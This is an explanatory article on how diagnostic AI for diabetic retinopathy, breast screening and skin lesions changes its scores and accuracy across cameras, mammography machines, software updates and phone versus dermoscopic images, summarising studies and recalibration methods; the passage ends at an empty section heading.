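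But when rejections count as referrals, a program can raise its sensitivity by rejecting more photographs. A program that rejected every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. In the EyeArt example, referring every rejected eye raises the number of healthy eyes referred from 136 to 265. Sensitivity calculated this way is informative only alongside a specificity that also counts rejections as referrals.

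It also assumes that patients attend the second appointment, which may be hard for someone who has to travel or take another day off work. If a specialist examined only half of the 20 rejected diseased eyes in the example, sensitivity would be 89.9%, about midway between the two extremes.

Eyenuk's summary gives "worst-case" figures for the final photographs, taken after dilation where needed. These count every rejected eye as an error, either a missed case if the eye is diseased or a false alarm if it is healthy. A clinic that treated all rejected eyes the same way could not make both kinds of error, so the worst case is a lower bound on performance. With dilation, only 12 of the 1,281 eyes remained ungradable, and the worst-case sensitivity and specificity were 94.7% and 85.4%.

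The same issue affects the ARDA results. Brant and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.0% for severe or proliferative retinopathy among gradable photographs, with four cases graded too low. Those figures imply about 134 diseased eyes, but the ophthalmologists had found 146. ARDA had probably rejected the other dozen as ungradable. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to about 89%. The programme referred patients with ungradable photographs, and it also referred the four undergraded cases because ARDA had graded them as moderate. All 146 therefore led to referral, but the programme had to refer about a fifth of its patients because of image quality.

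### When the scores shift

The quality of an accepted photograph can still raise or lower a model's scores. Yip, Lim and colleagues (2020) showed this with file compression in *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*. They trained a network on 76,370 photographs from Singapore's national screening programme, all taken with one model of Topcon camera and averaging 350 kilobytes. They compressed 71,896 later photographs from the same programme and camera model to four smaller sizes, then tested the network on each version with its decision threshold fixed.

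| Average file size | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 KB (original) | 0.936 | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 300 KB | 0.921 | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| 250 KB | 0.900 | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| 200 KB | 0.896 | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| 150 KB | 0.891 | 90.5% | 72.4% |

Between 350 and 250 KB, sensitivity and specificity both fell, which suggests that compression was removing detail the network needed. Between 250 and 150 KB, sensitivity returned to its original value, but only because the network classified far more eyes as positive. Among 1,000 eyes without referable disease, it would raise 112 false alarms at 250 KB and 276 at 150 KB. The AUC fell by only 0.009 between those two sizes, so the change was mostly a shift in the network's scores.

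Yip and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image influenced the network. The network misclassified one healthy eye when the image was compressed to 150 KB. The influential areas in that image included blocky patches left by compression, which the network had apparently treated as signs of disease. A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms but lower sensitivity.

According to the paper's summary, performance drops when files are smaller than 250 KB, but the AUC was already significantly lower at 250 KB. Yip and colleagues also cite British screening guidance that recommends files of at least 400 KB, which is larger than their original images. File size is a rough guide to image quality, because a larger photograph needs a larger file to preserve the same detail.

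In their review, Yip and colleagues state that different cameras do not affect performance, citing results that Ting and colleagues published in 2017. The AUC was 0.929 on Canon images, 0.948 on Topcon, 0.964 on Zeiss and 0.949 on FundusVue. But each camera's images came from a different group of patients, in Beijing, in Guangdong or at one of two Hong Kong universities. Yip and colleagues use several of the same datasets to argue that the type of study and the graders' qualifications don't matter either. Because the cameras, patients, study types and graders all varied together, similar AUCs can't show that any one of them has no effect. Specificity did vary, from 88.5% on the Canon images to 81.3% on the Zeiss images, but the design can't show whether the cameras were responsible.

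### When disease is missed

The number of photographs per eye limits what any software can find. Yip and colleagues tested this on 1,403 eyes from a study of African Americans, each photographed with a seven-picture protocol. The network's sensitivity was 90.0% with all seven pictures, 82.6% with two and 78.4% with only the picture centred on the macula. Only 90 of the eyes had referable disease, so the estimates are imprecise. In an example from the Singapore images, the lesions lay mostly below the macula and towards the nose, where a single picture would probably have missed them, and recalibrating the scores could not recover such a case.

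Software can also miss disease in images that it accepts. In the Indian study where the program rejected only four eyes, it detected 78.9% of referable retinopathy and 26.5% of macular oedema, missing 25 of the 34 eyes with oedema. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for retinopathy of any grade, but it appears to have swapped the two. The program found retinopathy in 124 eyes and human graders found it in 189, so the program's sensitivity was at most 66%. The study had no second camera for comparison, so it can't show how much of the missed disease was due to the images.

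Running many programs on the same photographs can help to distinguish a poor image from a poor program. If most programs detect the disease and one doesn't, the lesions were probably visible. Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, with 156 patients and a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora. The study lists the camera's maker among its affiliations. Such comparisons used to be rare. Grzybowski and Brona (2021) counted only two earlier ones in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*. These studies compare finished products, whereas D'Amour and colleagues tested ten equally accurate variants of one retinal model on a new camera.

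### Authorisations that name cameras

US authorisations for retinopathy software can name the cameras it may be used with. The FDA (2020) cleared EyeArt in August 2020 for use with only two Canon models, the CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF. In 2023 the regulator cleared a new version that could also use the Topcon NW400. Both decisions followed the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. EyeArt's instructions also require two 45-degree photographs per eye, each of at least 1.69 megapixels.

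To support EyeArt's use with the Topcon camera, Eyenuk ran a paired study at six sites that had supplied no training data. The accuracy analysis covered 336 eyes of 171 people, photographed with both makes of camera. Graders at the University of Wisconsin set the reference grades from separate, more extensive photographs without seeing EyeArt's results. The results for more than mild retinopathy were as follows.

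| Measure | Canon | Topcon NW400 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, accepted images | 95.9% (70/73) | 94.4% (68/72) |
| Sensitivity, rejections counted as missed | 94.6% (70/74) | 91.9% (68/74) |
| Specificity, accepted images | 86.4% (216/250) | 91.1% (226/248) |

Counting rejected images widens the gap in sensitivity, but only to two eyes. The difference in specificity is larger. EyeArt raised 34 false alarms on the Canon images and 22 on the Topcon images, which would be consistent with it giving slightly lower scores to Topcon images.

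Repeated photographs help separate the effect of the camera from ordinary variation between photographs. Among eyes without the disease, a negative result on one make of camera matched a negative result on the other 95.0% of the time. When different operators photographed the same people with different units of the Topcon, the corresponding figure was 97.2%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so changing the make of camera may have added little to the disagreement that comes from taking the photograph again.

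AEYE Health added the handheld Aurora camera to its program AEYE-DS, which had previously been cleared for the Topcon NW400. The FDA's summary (2024) describes two new studies, of 317 and 362 people, who were photographed with the Aurora but not with the Topcon. The operators had never photographed an eye before and could submit images up to six times. About 90% of participants needed no dilation, and the program returned a result for 99%. In the second study, only 75% received a result on the first attempt, so the 99% depends heavily on having time for retries.

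In the two Aurora studies, sensitivity was 92% and 93%, and specificity was 94% and 89%. The same algorithm had earlier reached a similar 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity with the Topcon, but on different patients. Only about 12% of participants had the disease, roughly 40 people per study, and the uncertainty range for sensitivity in the first study was 79% to 97%. The results support using the Aurora with this program, but they don't rule out moderately worse performance than with the Topcon.

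AEYE Health also had three novices photograph 21 people repeatedly with two Aurora units. The two units gave the same result in 60 of 62 comparisons. This tests variation between units of one camera model, so it does not show how results would change with a different camera model.

The EyeArt and AEYE-DS clearances show which cameras the companies had tested to the FDA's satisfaction. They don't establish that the software would fail on an unlisted camera. They suggest that the FDA accepts either a paired study or a new study on the added camera alone. A paired study is better at revealing a change in scores. AEYE Health's studies come closer to showing whether inexperienced staff can get usable photographs from a handheld camera.

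Eyenuk's 2023 application also covered changes to the software, including the part that assesses image quality. The company tested the new version on photographs it already had from 655 people, whereas testing the new camera required photographing patients again. The share of undilated eyes that received a result rose from 86.6% to 88.4%, and sensitivity among those eyes was almost unchanged, at 94.6% compared with 94.4%.

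## Breast screening AI across mammography machines, software updates and tomosynthesis

EyeArt may have given slightly lower scores to photographs from one make of camera. In breast screening, researchers have measured much larger shifts, in one case after a software update to mammography machines already in use.

Screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, usually taking two views of each breast. In most countries two people read every set of images, and the programme recalls a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. AI software could replace one of the readers or flag suspicious images for discussion. Fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that screening detects, so even a modest shift in the software's scores can overwhelm a clinic with false alarms.

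### How scores can shift while the AUC stays the same

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for healthy women and mean 2 for women with cancer. The difference between a random cancer score and a random healthy score then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

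With a threshold of 1.5, a new machine that raises or lowers every score by half a point has these effects:

| Machine | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 69% | 0.92 |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 15.9% | 84% | 0.92 |
| All scores 0.5 lower | 2.3% | 50% | 0.92 |

Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, the upward shift would add about 900 false alarms and catch nine more cancers. The downward shift would prevent about 440 false alarms and miss 11 more cancers. Moving the threshold by the same half point would undo either change.

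Pooling results from the two machines does not reveal the problem either. If half the women were screened on the original machine and half on the one whose images get higher scores, the overall AUC would only fall from 0.921 to 0.915.

Another common summary, Youden's index, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It does use a threshold, but in this example it rises from 0.62 to 0.68 after the upward shift, as if the model had improved. The index weights percentage points of sensitivity and specificity equally, although in this population one point of specificity represents about 99 women and one point of sensitivity represents less than one.

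### Three machines in one Swiss programme

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 past examinations from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The images came from six sites and three machine models, made by Siemens, Philips and GE. Screening had detected 115 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 15, called interval cancers, within a year of an examination that had seemed clear.

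ProFound AI scores each examination from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. After adjusting for age, breast density, family history and other differences between the women, Blum and colleagues found that Philips examinations still scored about 10 points lower on average than the others. The median score for screen-detected cancers was 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and only 28 on Philips, so a radiologist used to Siemens scores could easily dismiss a typical cancer imaged on the Philips machine.

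Blum and colleagues then chose the threshold with the highest Youden's index for all the machines together and for each machine separately. The general threshold was 23, and the separate ones were 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE.

| Machine | Cancers | Flagged, general threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
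| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 76.9% | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 95.4% | 8.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| All | 130 | 18.6% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 12.7% | 85.4% | 87.7% |

With separate thresholds, the program caught four more cancers on Philips machines and two fewer on Siemens machines. The effect on workload was much larger, as the program flagged about 1,300 fewer examinations. It still flagged twice as many examinations as the 6.3% that the radiologists had discussed in a consensus meeting.

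The shift in scores is well established because it is based on more than 5,000 examinations per machine. The sensitivities are much less certain, since a single cancer changes the figure by almost 3 percentage points for Philips and almost 5 for GE. With the general threshold, sensitivity was 25 points lower on Philips than on Siemens. A rough 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from 8 to 42 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With separate thresholds, the gap shrinks to 11 points, and the interval runs from 26 points lower on Philips to 5 points higher.

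Blum and colleagues conclude that the AI performed poorly on the Philips machine even with a threshold set for that machine, and that screening programmes may need to stop using AI on some machines. The evidence is mixed. The Philips threshold also gave a higher specificity than the Siemens one, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the Philips cancers. However, 12 of the 15 interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which had not yet been visible, were on Siemens, and these lowered the AI's overall sensitivity there. Among screen-detected cancers alone, the AI flagged 58 of 62 on Siemens and 25 of 33 on Philips. It may really be worse at separating cancers from healthy breasts on Philips images, but the evidence comes from only a few women.

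*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup. Screening on the Philips machines detected 33 in two years. At that rate, reaching 150 would take about nine years, and the machines' software would probably change before then.

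Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to split the data, so they chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. Each site used only one machine model at a time, so differences in how staff positioned the women may have contributed to the differences in scores. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This would fit the low Philips scores, but iCAD has not published the details.

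### When the machine's software changes

The clearest evidence about software updates comes from the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers there ran Mia, a program made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. The images came from five machines of the same Hologic model, which nobody had previously used to evaluate Mia.

Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron then used some of the local examinations to set a higher threshold, which revealed that the recall rate on four of the machines had jumped on the date each machine's software was upgraded from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% on the old version and 24% to 39% on the new one.

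This evidence is unusually strong because the four machines received the upgrade on different dates and the jumps matched each machine's own date. A seasonal effect or a change in the women attending would not explain that pattern. Mia did not change during the study, and the upgrade had no obvious effect on the human first readers, whose specificity was 95.1% before it and 95.6% after.

Kheiron eventually set one threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. On examinations not used to set them, these thresholds reduced Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%, while its sensitivity for screen-detected cancers fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. The first reader had found 86.1% of the same cancers and recalled 5.4% of the women. Mia had been unusable before recalibration and was plausible as a second reader afterward, although it would still raise many more false alarms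 than a person.

Google's mammography system showed a similar pattern when Kelly and colleagues tested it on 115,973 examinations from five English screening services. It performed consistently across Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But it recalled 10.9% of women imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia, a difference that a comparison by manufacturer would have missed.

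They then ran the system on new examinations at 12 London sites, without showing the results to the radiologists. The AUC was 0.98, as it had been on the older images. But the system's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's rates in the next period fell to 6.7% and 10%, the second still more than twice the human rate.

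The team had set the original thresholds on images about eight years older. Kelly and colleagues think the newer machines contributed to the shift, but the human readers had also become more cautious about recalling women, and the mix of cases had changed. Unlike the Scottish upgrades, these changes had no separate dates, so the London results can't show how much each one contributed.

### Recalibrating without knowing who has cancer

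A screening service that installs a new machine has scores within days but may wait months or years to learn which women had cancer. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed a method that needs only the scores. Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron. The method, called unsupervised prediction alignment, has three steps:

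1. Run the model on a reference set of examinations from the familiar machine and on a recent set from the new one. For each set, work out what share of examinations falls at or below each score.
2. Match scores that have the same rank. If 90% of examinations on the new machine score below 0.4, and 90% on the familiar machine score below 0.6, then 0.4 on the new machine becomes 0.6. Straight lines between the matched points cover the scores in between.
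3. Convert every later score from the new machine in this way and apply the original threshold.

In symbols, if F_new and F_ref are the cumulative distributions of scores on the two machines, a new score s becomes

s' = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)).

In the worked example, where the new machine adds 0.5 to every score, this formula subtracts 0.5 and restores the original sensitivity and specificity.

To test the method, Roschewitz and colleagues trained a cancer detection model and set its threshold on Hologic images so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. They then ran it on images from three other makes of machine. The AUC did not drop much on any of them, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer equal. Alignment largely restored the balance, both here and on pathology slides from hospitals not included in training.

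Alignment raised Youden's index from 0.30 to 0.65 on images from IMS Giotto machines. The index went from 0.60 to 0.59 on Siemens images and stayed at 0.64 on GE images, so there the method exchanged one kind of error for the other without reducing the sum of the two error rates. A screening service might still want this, because it restores the balance between the two errors that the service had originally chosen.

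About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough for good results, and a busy screening site can collect that many in about a week. The method also preserves the scores' meaning better than setting a new threshold does. The model's average calibration error was 0.13 on the familiar machine, 0.29 on the new one and 0.14 after alignment.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a simulated software update, which they made by sharpening Hologic images. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly, and the method corrected it using scores from the previous two weeks. Sharpness also differs between real machines. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, by Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), includes sample images in which Hologic's emphasize sharp features the most and Siemens's the least. But the simulation doesn't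 establish that the Scottish upgrade worked by sharpening the images.

### When alignment makes things worse

The method assumes that the machine is the only thing that has changed. Suppose a hospital moves the worked example's model from screening, where 1% of women have cancer, to a clinic where 10% do. The machine is the same, so the scores need no correction. But alignment would keep 7.3% of examinations above the threshold, as in screening, when the correct share is 12.9%. This is equivalent to raising the threshold from 1.5 to about 1.97, which would reduce sensitivity from 69% to 51%.

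Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend monitoring the patients as well as the scores, and waiting a few days before applying a correction so that someone can look for other causes. If the new cancer rate is known, the service can also resample the reference set to match it.

Alignment also can't fix a poor ranking, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If ProFound AI really is worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts on Philips images, neither alignment nor a new threshold would help, and the model would need more training on Philips images.

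Another option is to convert a model's outputs using known measurements. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* describes separate models for each manufacturer and gives a slope and intercept for converting their outputs to the scale of Volpara, an established density program. Breast density, the amount of glandular tissue in the breast, affects cancer risk. Without such a conversion, the same risk threshold could put similar women in different groups depending on the machine.

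### How much machines vary within one country

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 UK mammography systems from January 2023 to February 2024. It took them from the file headers of routine test images of a plastic block with breast-like structures.

The audit covered seven machine models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software and between three and ten versions or settings of image processing. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines all used different processing settings. One centre had a Siemens processing set-up that appeared nowhere else in the audit. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, with only about a third at the standard level. A higher dose makes the image less noisy but lengthens the exposure, so the woman is more likely to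 move during it.

Mackenzie and colleagues also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024. Between two and six software versions were in use at any time. One version lasted ten years, while others were used for only one or two. Updates changed features such as the brightness of the skin line, the appearance of implants and the dose for small breasts, and the manufacturers' notes did not always describe the changes fully. Some updates can't be reversed if they harm the AI's performance.

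The audit did not run any AI software, so it can't show which of these differences matter, and many may have no effect. It does show that a held-out device test with one machine per manufacturer covers only a small part of the variation in a national programme, and that this variation keeps changing after the test.

Mackenzie and colleagues suggest training AI on the raw detector data, which image processing doesn't affect. But hospitals rarely keep these data, because radiologists read the processed images.

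Monitoring the share of women flagged is a practical substitute for testing every configuration. With 250 examinations a week, the model in the worked example would normally flag about 18 women, give or take four. After the half-point upward shift it would flag about 41, which would be obvious within a week. But only one or two of the 250 women would have cancer, so a loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed for much longer. Smaller shifts would also be hard to see, and Kelly and colleagues found large week-to-week variation even among human readers at the London sites.

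These problems don't rule out a benefit from AI. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study, the main AI workflow found 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading without recalling more women.

### Studies that found little difference between vendors

*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the accuracy of the program Transpara does not depend on the mammography machine. Transpara, which had been trained on images from both Siemens and Hologic machines, was tested on 17,777 screening examinations from one European institution. About two thirds came from Siemens machines and the rest from Hologic. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens and 0.92 on Hologic.

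The results at a fixed threshold are less reassuring. Transpara scores examinations from 1 to 10, and the median score was 5.8 on Siemens and 4.9 on Hologic, a statistically significant difference. At a threshold of 10, sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic, and specificity was 86.4% and 89.7%, respectively. Hologic's lower scores, lower sensitivity and higher specificity, with almost the same AUC, match the effect of a downward shift in the worked example.

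The sensitivity gap may still be due to chance, since Transpara caught 73 of 81 cancers on Siemens machines and 27 of 33 on Hologic machines. The difference in specificity is more reliable because it is based on thousands of healthy women. Transpara would flag 136 of every 1,000 healthy women on Siemens and 103 on Hologic. That difference is far smaller than the shifts in Switzerland and Scotland, and some screening programmes might accept it.

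The 95% interval for the difference in AUC between vendors ran from -0.05 to 0.07, so the study could have missed a moderate loss on either machine.

Riveira-Martin and colleagues found an AUC of 0.85 in the lower-dose half of the Hologic examinations and 0.96 in the higher-dose half. They call the difference not statistically significant (p = 0.476), but their 95% interval for it, 0.003 to 0.23, excludes zero, which is inconsistent with that p-value. The result may have more to do with breast thickness than dose, because thicker breasts receive higher doses. There were also few cancers in either half. But UK dose settings vary widely, and this result is hardly evidence that dose doesn't matter.

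The Transpara study and Google's similar results on three makes of machine suggest that a program trained on images from several vendors can often rank examinations well on all of those vendors' machines. They give much less support for using one threshold everywhere. The Scottish and Swiss programs were also trained on several vendors' images, and their scores still shifted.

### Tomosynthesis and synthetic mammograms

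An ordinary mammogram flattens the whole breast into one image, so overlapping tissue can hide a tumour or look like one. Digital breast tomosynthesis reduces this problem by taking low-dose images from different angles as the X-ray tube moves through an arc. A computer then combines the images into a stack of thin slices. A breast compressed to 59 mm, the median in the Transpara study, would produce about 60 slices spaced 1 mm apart.

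Radiologists still find a flat image useful for seeing the whole breast and comparing it with earlier mammograms. Many machines compute this image, called a synthetic mammogram, from the tomosynthesis data, which avoids the added radiation of a separate mammogram. Synthetic mammograms differ from ordinary ones in sharpness and noise, and the computation may brighten small calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer.

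A model trained on ordinary mammograms can usually process a synthetic one without an error message, but the change resembles a major update to the image processing. The model's scores may shift, which recalibration could correct, or it may rank cancers less well, which requires further training. An AUC measured on synthetic images helps distinguish these two problems, but setting a threshold requires the scores themselves.

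A full stack of slices is harder to handle. The simplest approach is to run the model on every slice and keep the highest score, but this gives a healthy breast many chances to produce a false alarm. If each slice had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold and the slices were independent, the chance that at least one of 60 would exceed it is

1 - 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%.

Neighbouring slices look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold set on single mammograms would still be far too low. Taking the highest score can also worsen the ranking, because a healthy breast may by chance score higher than one with a tumour.

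Developers therefore usually adapt the model as well as the threshold. They can start with a network trained on ordinary mammograms, which are much more plentiful, and continue training it on labelled tomosynthesis slices. Some methods gather the most suspicious region from each part of the stack into a single flat image, then train a model on those images. Others process several neighbouring slices together so the network can learn whether a suspicious shape continues from one slice to the next.

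The results from Switzerland, Scotland and London come from ordinary digital mammograms, so they don't show how well the same programs would handle tomosynthesis. Some clinics take an ordinary mammogram and a tomosynthesis scan during the same compression of the breast. Researchers could run a model on both the ordinary mammogram and the synthetic image made from the tomosynthesis scan, and compare its results for the same breast without an extra examination.

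## Skin lesion classifiers on dermoscopic images and smartphone photographs

Dermatologists often take two pictures of a suspicious mole, one with an ordinary camera or phone and one through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own light. Neither picture involves radiation, so researchers could easily compare a model's results on both pictures of the same lesion, but few have. Of the 53 studies of skin cancer diagnosis covered by *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024), only eight used both kinds of image. Most evidence on moving a model from dermatoscopes to phones comes from comparisons in which the patients also differed.

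### What a dermatoscope adds

Glare from the skin's surface hides the structures beneath. Some dermatoscopes reduce the glare by pressing against the skin through a film of alcohol, oil or gel, which lets more light pass into the skin. Others use polarised light and a filter that blocks the glare, so they don't have to touch the skin. Both reveal pigment networks and small blood vessels that the naked eye misses, although they don't show exactly the same structures. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* cites reports that dermoscopy improved diagnostic sensitivity by 10% to 30%.

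A phone held some distance away records little of this detail, and the lighting, distance and focus vary from one photograph to the next. The photograph also shows the surrounding skin, which helps a dermatologist judge whether a mole looks different from nearby moles. But the wider view can include clothing and shadows that were absent from the dermoscopic images used to train a model.

Dermoscopic images and phone photographs usually show different lesions. Clinicians tend to use a dermatoscope on spots that might be cancer, while phone users may photograph a rash or an insect bite. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (2024) lists selection bias among the weaknesses of most public dermoscopic collections. The mix of conditions may matter more than picture quality. Rikhye and colleagues compared photographs taken by clinicians and by patients, and identified the mix of conditions as the main reason that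 models did worse on new images (cited in Dolphin and Knowles, *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, 2026).

### Dermatologist-level models on seven test sets

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained models to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi (ordinary moles). They trained their main model, Model A, on both dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs. They tested it on three datasets of hand-picked, high-quality images and four datasets from routine care.

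Dermatologists had judged the images in three of the seven sets, and Model A did about as well as their average on each. One of these sets contained 101 lesions from teledermatology, in which a clinic photographs a lesion and sends the pictures to a dermatologist elsewhere. Young and colleagues set the decision threshold for this set at a 20.9% predicted probability of melanoma, which gave Model A about the same sensitivity as the dermatologists had when deciding whether to biopsy.

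For 79 of the lesions, the clinic had taken more than one photograph during the same visit. Model A scored at least one photograph above the threshold and at least one below it for 24 of these lesions (30%), so the advice to the patient would have depended on which photograph the clinic submitted.

The researchers then rotated or flipped individual images, or changed their brightness and contrast. These changes moved 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%) across the threshold, even though Model A had seen the same kinds of alteration during training. Most predictions changed little, however. Across the three sets that dermatologists had judged, the median change in predicted probability was 0.014, which is enough to change the classification only of a lesion already close to the threshold.

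Model A was also overconfident. Young and colleagues had adjusted its probabilities on validation images from the same sources as the training images. Its accuracy on those images implied that it would be right 90.7% of the time, but it was right 77.2% of the time on the teledermatology set. Both figures are for the model's preferred diagnosis, which uses a threshold of 50%, rather than its biopsy advice, which uses 20.9%.

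Model A handled unfamiliar kinds of lesion poorly even when the images came from a familiar source. Young and colleagues tested it on actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and seborrheic keratoses (harmless, often wart-like growths) from a public archive that had also supplied training images. The model could only classify lesions as melanoma or nevus, and its confidence on these images was similar to its confidence on real melanomas. A phone app that accepts any photograph would receive many images of such lesions.

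### Comparing the 30% with the 15.8%

The repeat photographs changed more decisions than the simulated alterations, which suggests that the alterations understate the variation in a real clinic. But the two percentages cover different groups of lesions, so they are not strictly comparable. Clinics may take extra photographs of lesions that are worrying or hard to capture, and a model's scores for these lesions may be more likely to lie near the threshold.

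The number of views matters as well. Suppose each photograph of a lesion has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that k photographs do not all give the same decision is

1 - pᵏ - (1 - p)ᵏ.

If each photograph of a lesion independently has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that the photographs get different classifications is 18% for two photographs, 27% for three and 41% for five. The same model therefore looks less consistent in a clinic that takes more pictures. The figure from simulated rotations has the same problem, since testing more angles gives each lesion more chances to cross the threshold.

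The repeat photographs also differed in ways that the simulation did not cover. Young and colleagues counted any set of images from one visit as repeats, including views from different angles and at different magnifications, and give pictures with and without a dermatoscope as an example. A change of decision may be reasonable after a closer view, which can contain new information, but is harder to defend after rotation, which adds no information about the lesion. A fairer comparison would test each lesion with one real repeat and one simulated alteration.

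### A dermoscopic model on ordinary photographs

The same study suggests that changing instruments can be less harmful than expected. Model B, which Young and colleagues trained only on dermoscopic images, performed comparably to dermatologists on ordinary photographs. An earlier German study had found the same. Some signs of melanoma, such as uneven colour and an irregular border, are visible without a dermatoscope, so a model could learn them from either kind of image.

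The model may still have been less accurate on photographs than on dermoscopic images, even though it matched dermatologists. Dermatologists also find melanoma harder to recognise without a dermatoscope, and here they had to judge from the picture alone. The photographs were hand-picked for quality and showed only melanomas and nevi, so the test didn't cover poor pictures or unfamiliar lesions.

### A test that needs no diagnosis

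Confirming that a mole is harmless normally takes a biopsy or a long period of observation, so a clinic may have few lesions with a certain diagnosis. Repeat photographs can reveal a model's errors without a diagnosis. If a model classifies a lesion as melanoma in one photograph and as a nevus in another taken a minute later, at least one answer is wrong. With two photographs per lesion, the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, so a model that gives conflicting answers on 20% of lesions is wrong on at least 10% of photographs.

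The test can't show that a model is accurate, because a model that called every lesion harmless would be perfectly consistent. *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening*, which argues for such tests in another field, compares a model to a thermometer that should give nearly the same reading twice in a row. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low would pass this test because its readings are consistent, even though they are wrong.

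The size of a disagreement also matters. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, a model sorted phone photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate and precancer. It put two photographs from the same visit in the same category for 79% of women. Most disagreements involved the indeterminate category, and only 23 of 920 women (2.5%) received "normal" from one photograph and "precancer" from the other. Young and colleagues used a single threshold with no indeterminate category, so a small change in score could move an image from one class to the other.

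Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*, avoided unequal numbers of views by collecting six dermoscopic photographs of each of 656 suspicious lesions. Dermatologists at eight German hospitals took the photographs, varying the angle, the position and whether the light was polarised. The researchers trained a melanoma model on two public datasets and measured the gap between its highest and lowest confidence for the same lesion. The gap averaged 0.094 across two photographs and was more than half as large again, at 0.149, across three.

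They then tried to make the model's predictions more stable by averaging them. Averaging over pairs of real photographs reduced the gap from 0.149 to 0.115. If the variation between photographs were purely random, averaging two would divide the gap by about √2, to about 0.105, so much of the variation seems to be random error that extra photographs can reduce.

Averaging over rotated, zoomed and brightened copies of one photograph raised the AUC from 0.905 to 0.929, almost the same as the 0.930 from real photographs. But the model's confidence still varied at least as much between real photographs as it had without averaging, a problem that a developer could not have seen from the AUC alone. The copies probably failed to reproduce some of the differences between real photographs. Hekler and colleagues mention reflections and partly hidden lesions, which remain in every copy of a flawed photograph.

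Researchers have also tested commercial products this way. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* contains the images from a study of two commercial networks. It has 117 series of five consecutive images, covering 116 lesions from 66 patients. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, used sequential images to test a network certified for medical use in Europe.

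### The same lesion through a phone and a dermatoscope

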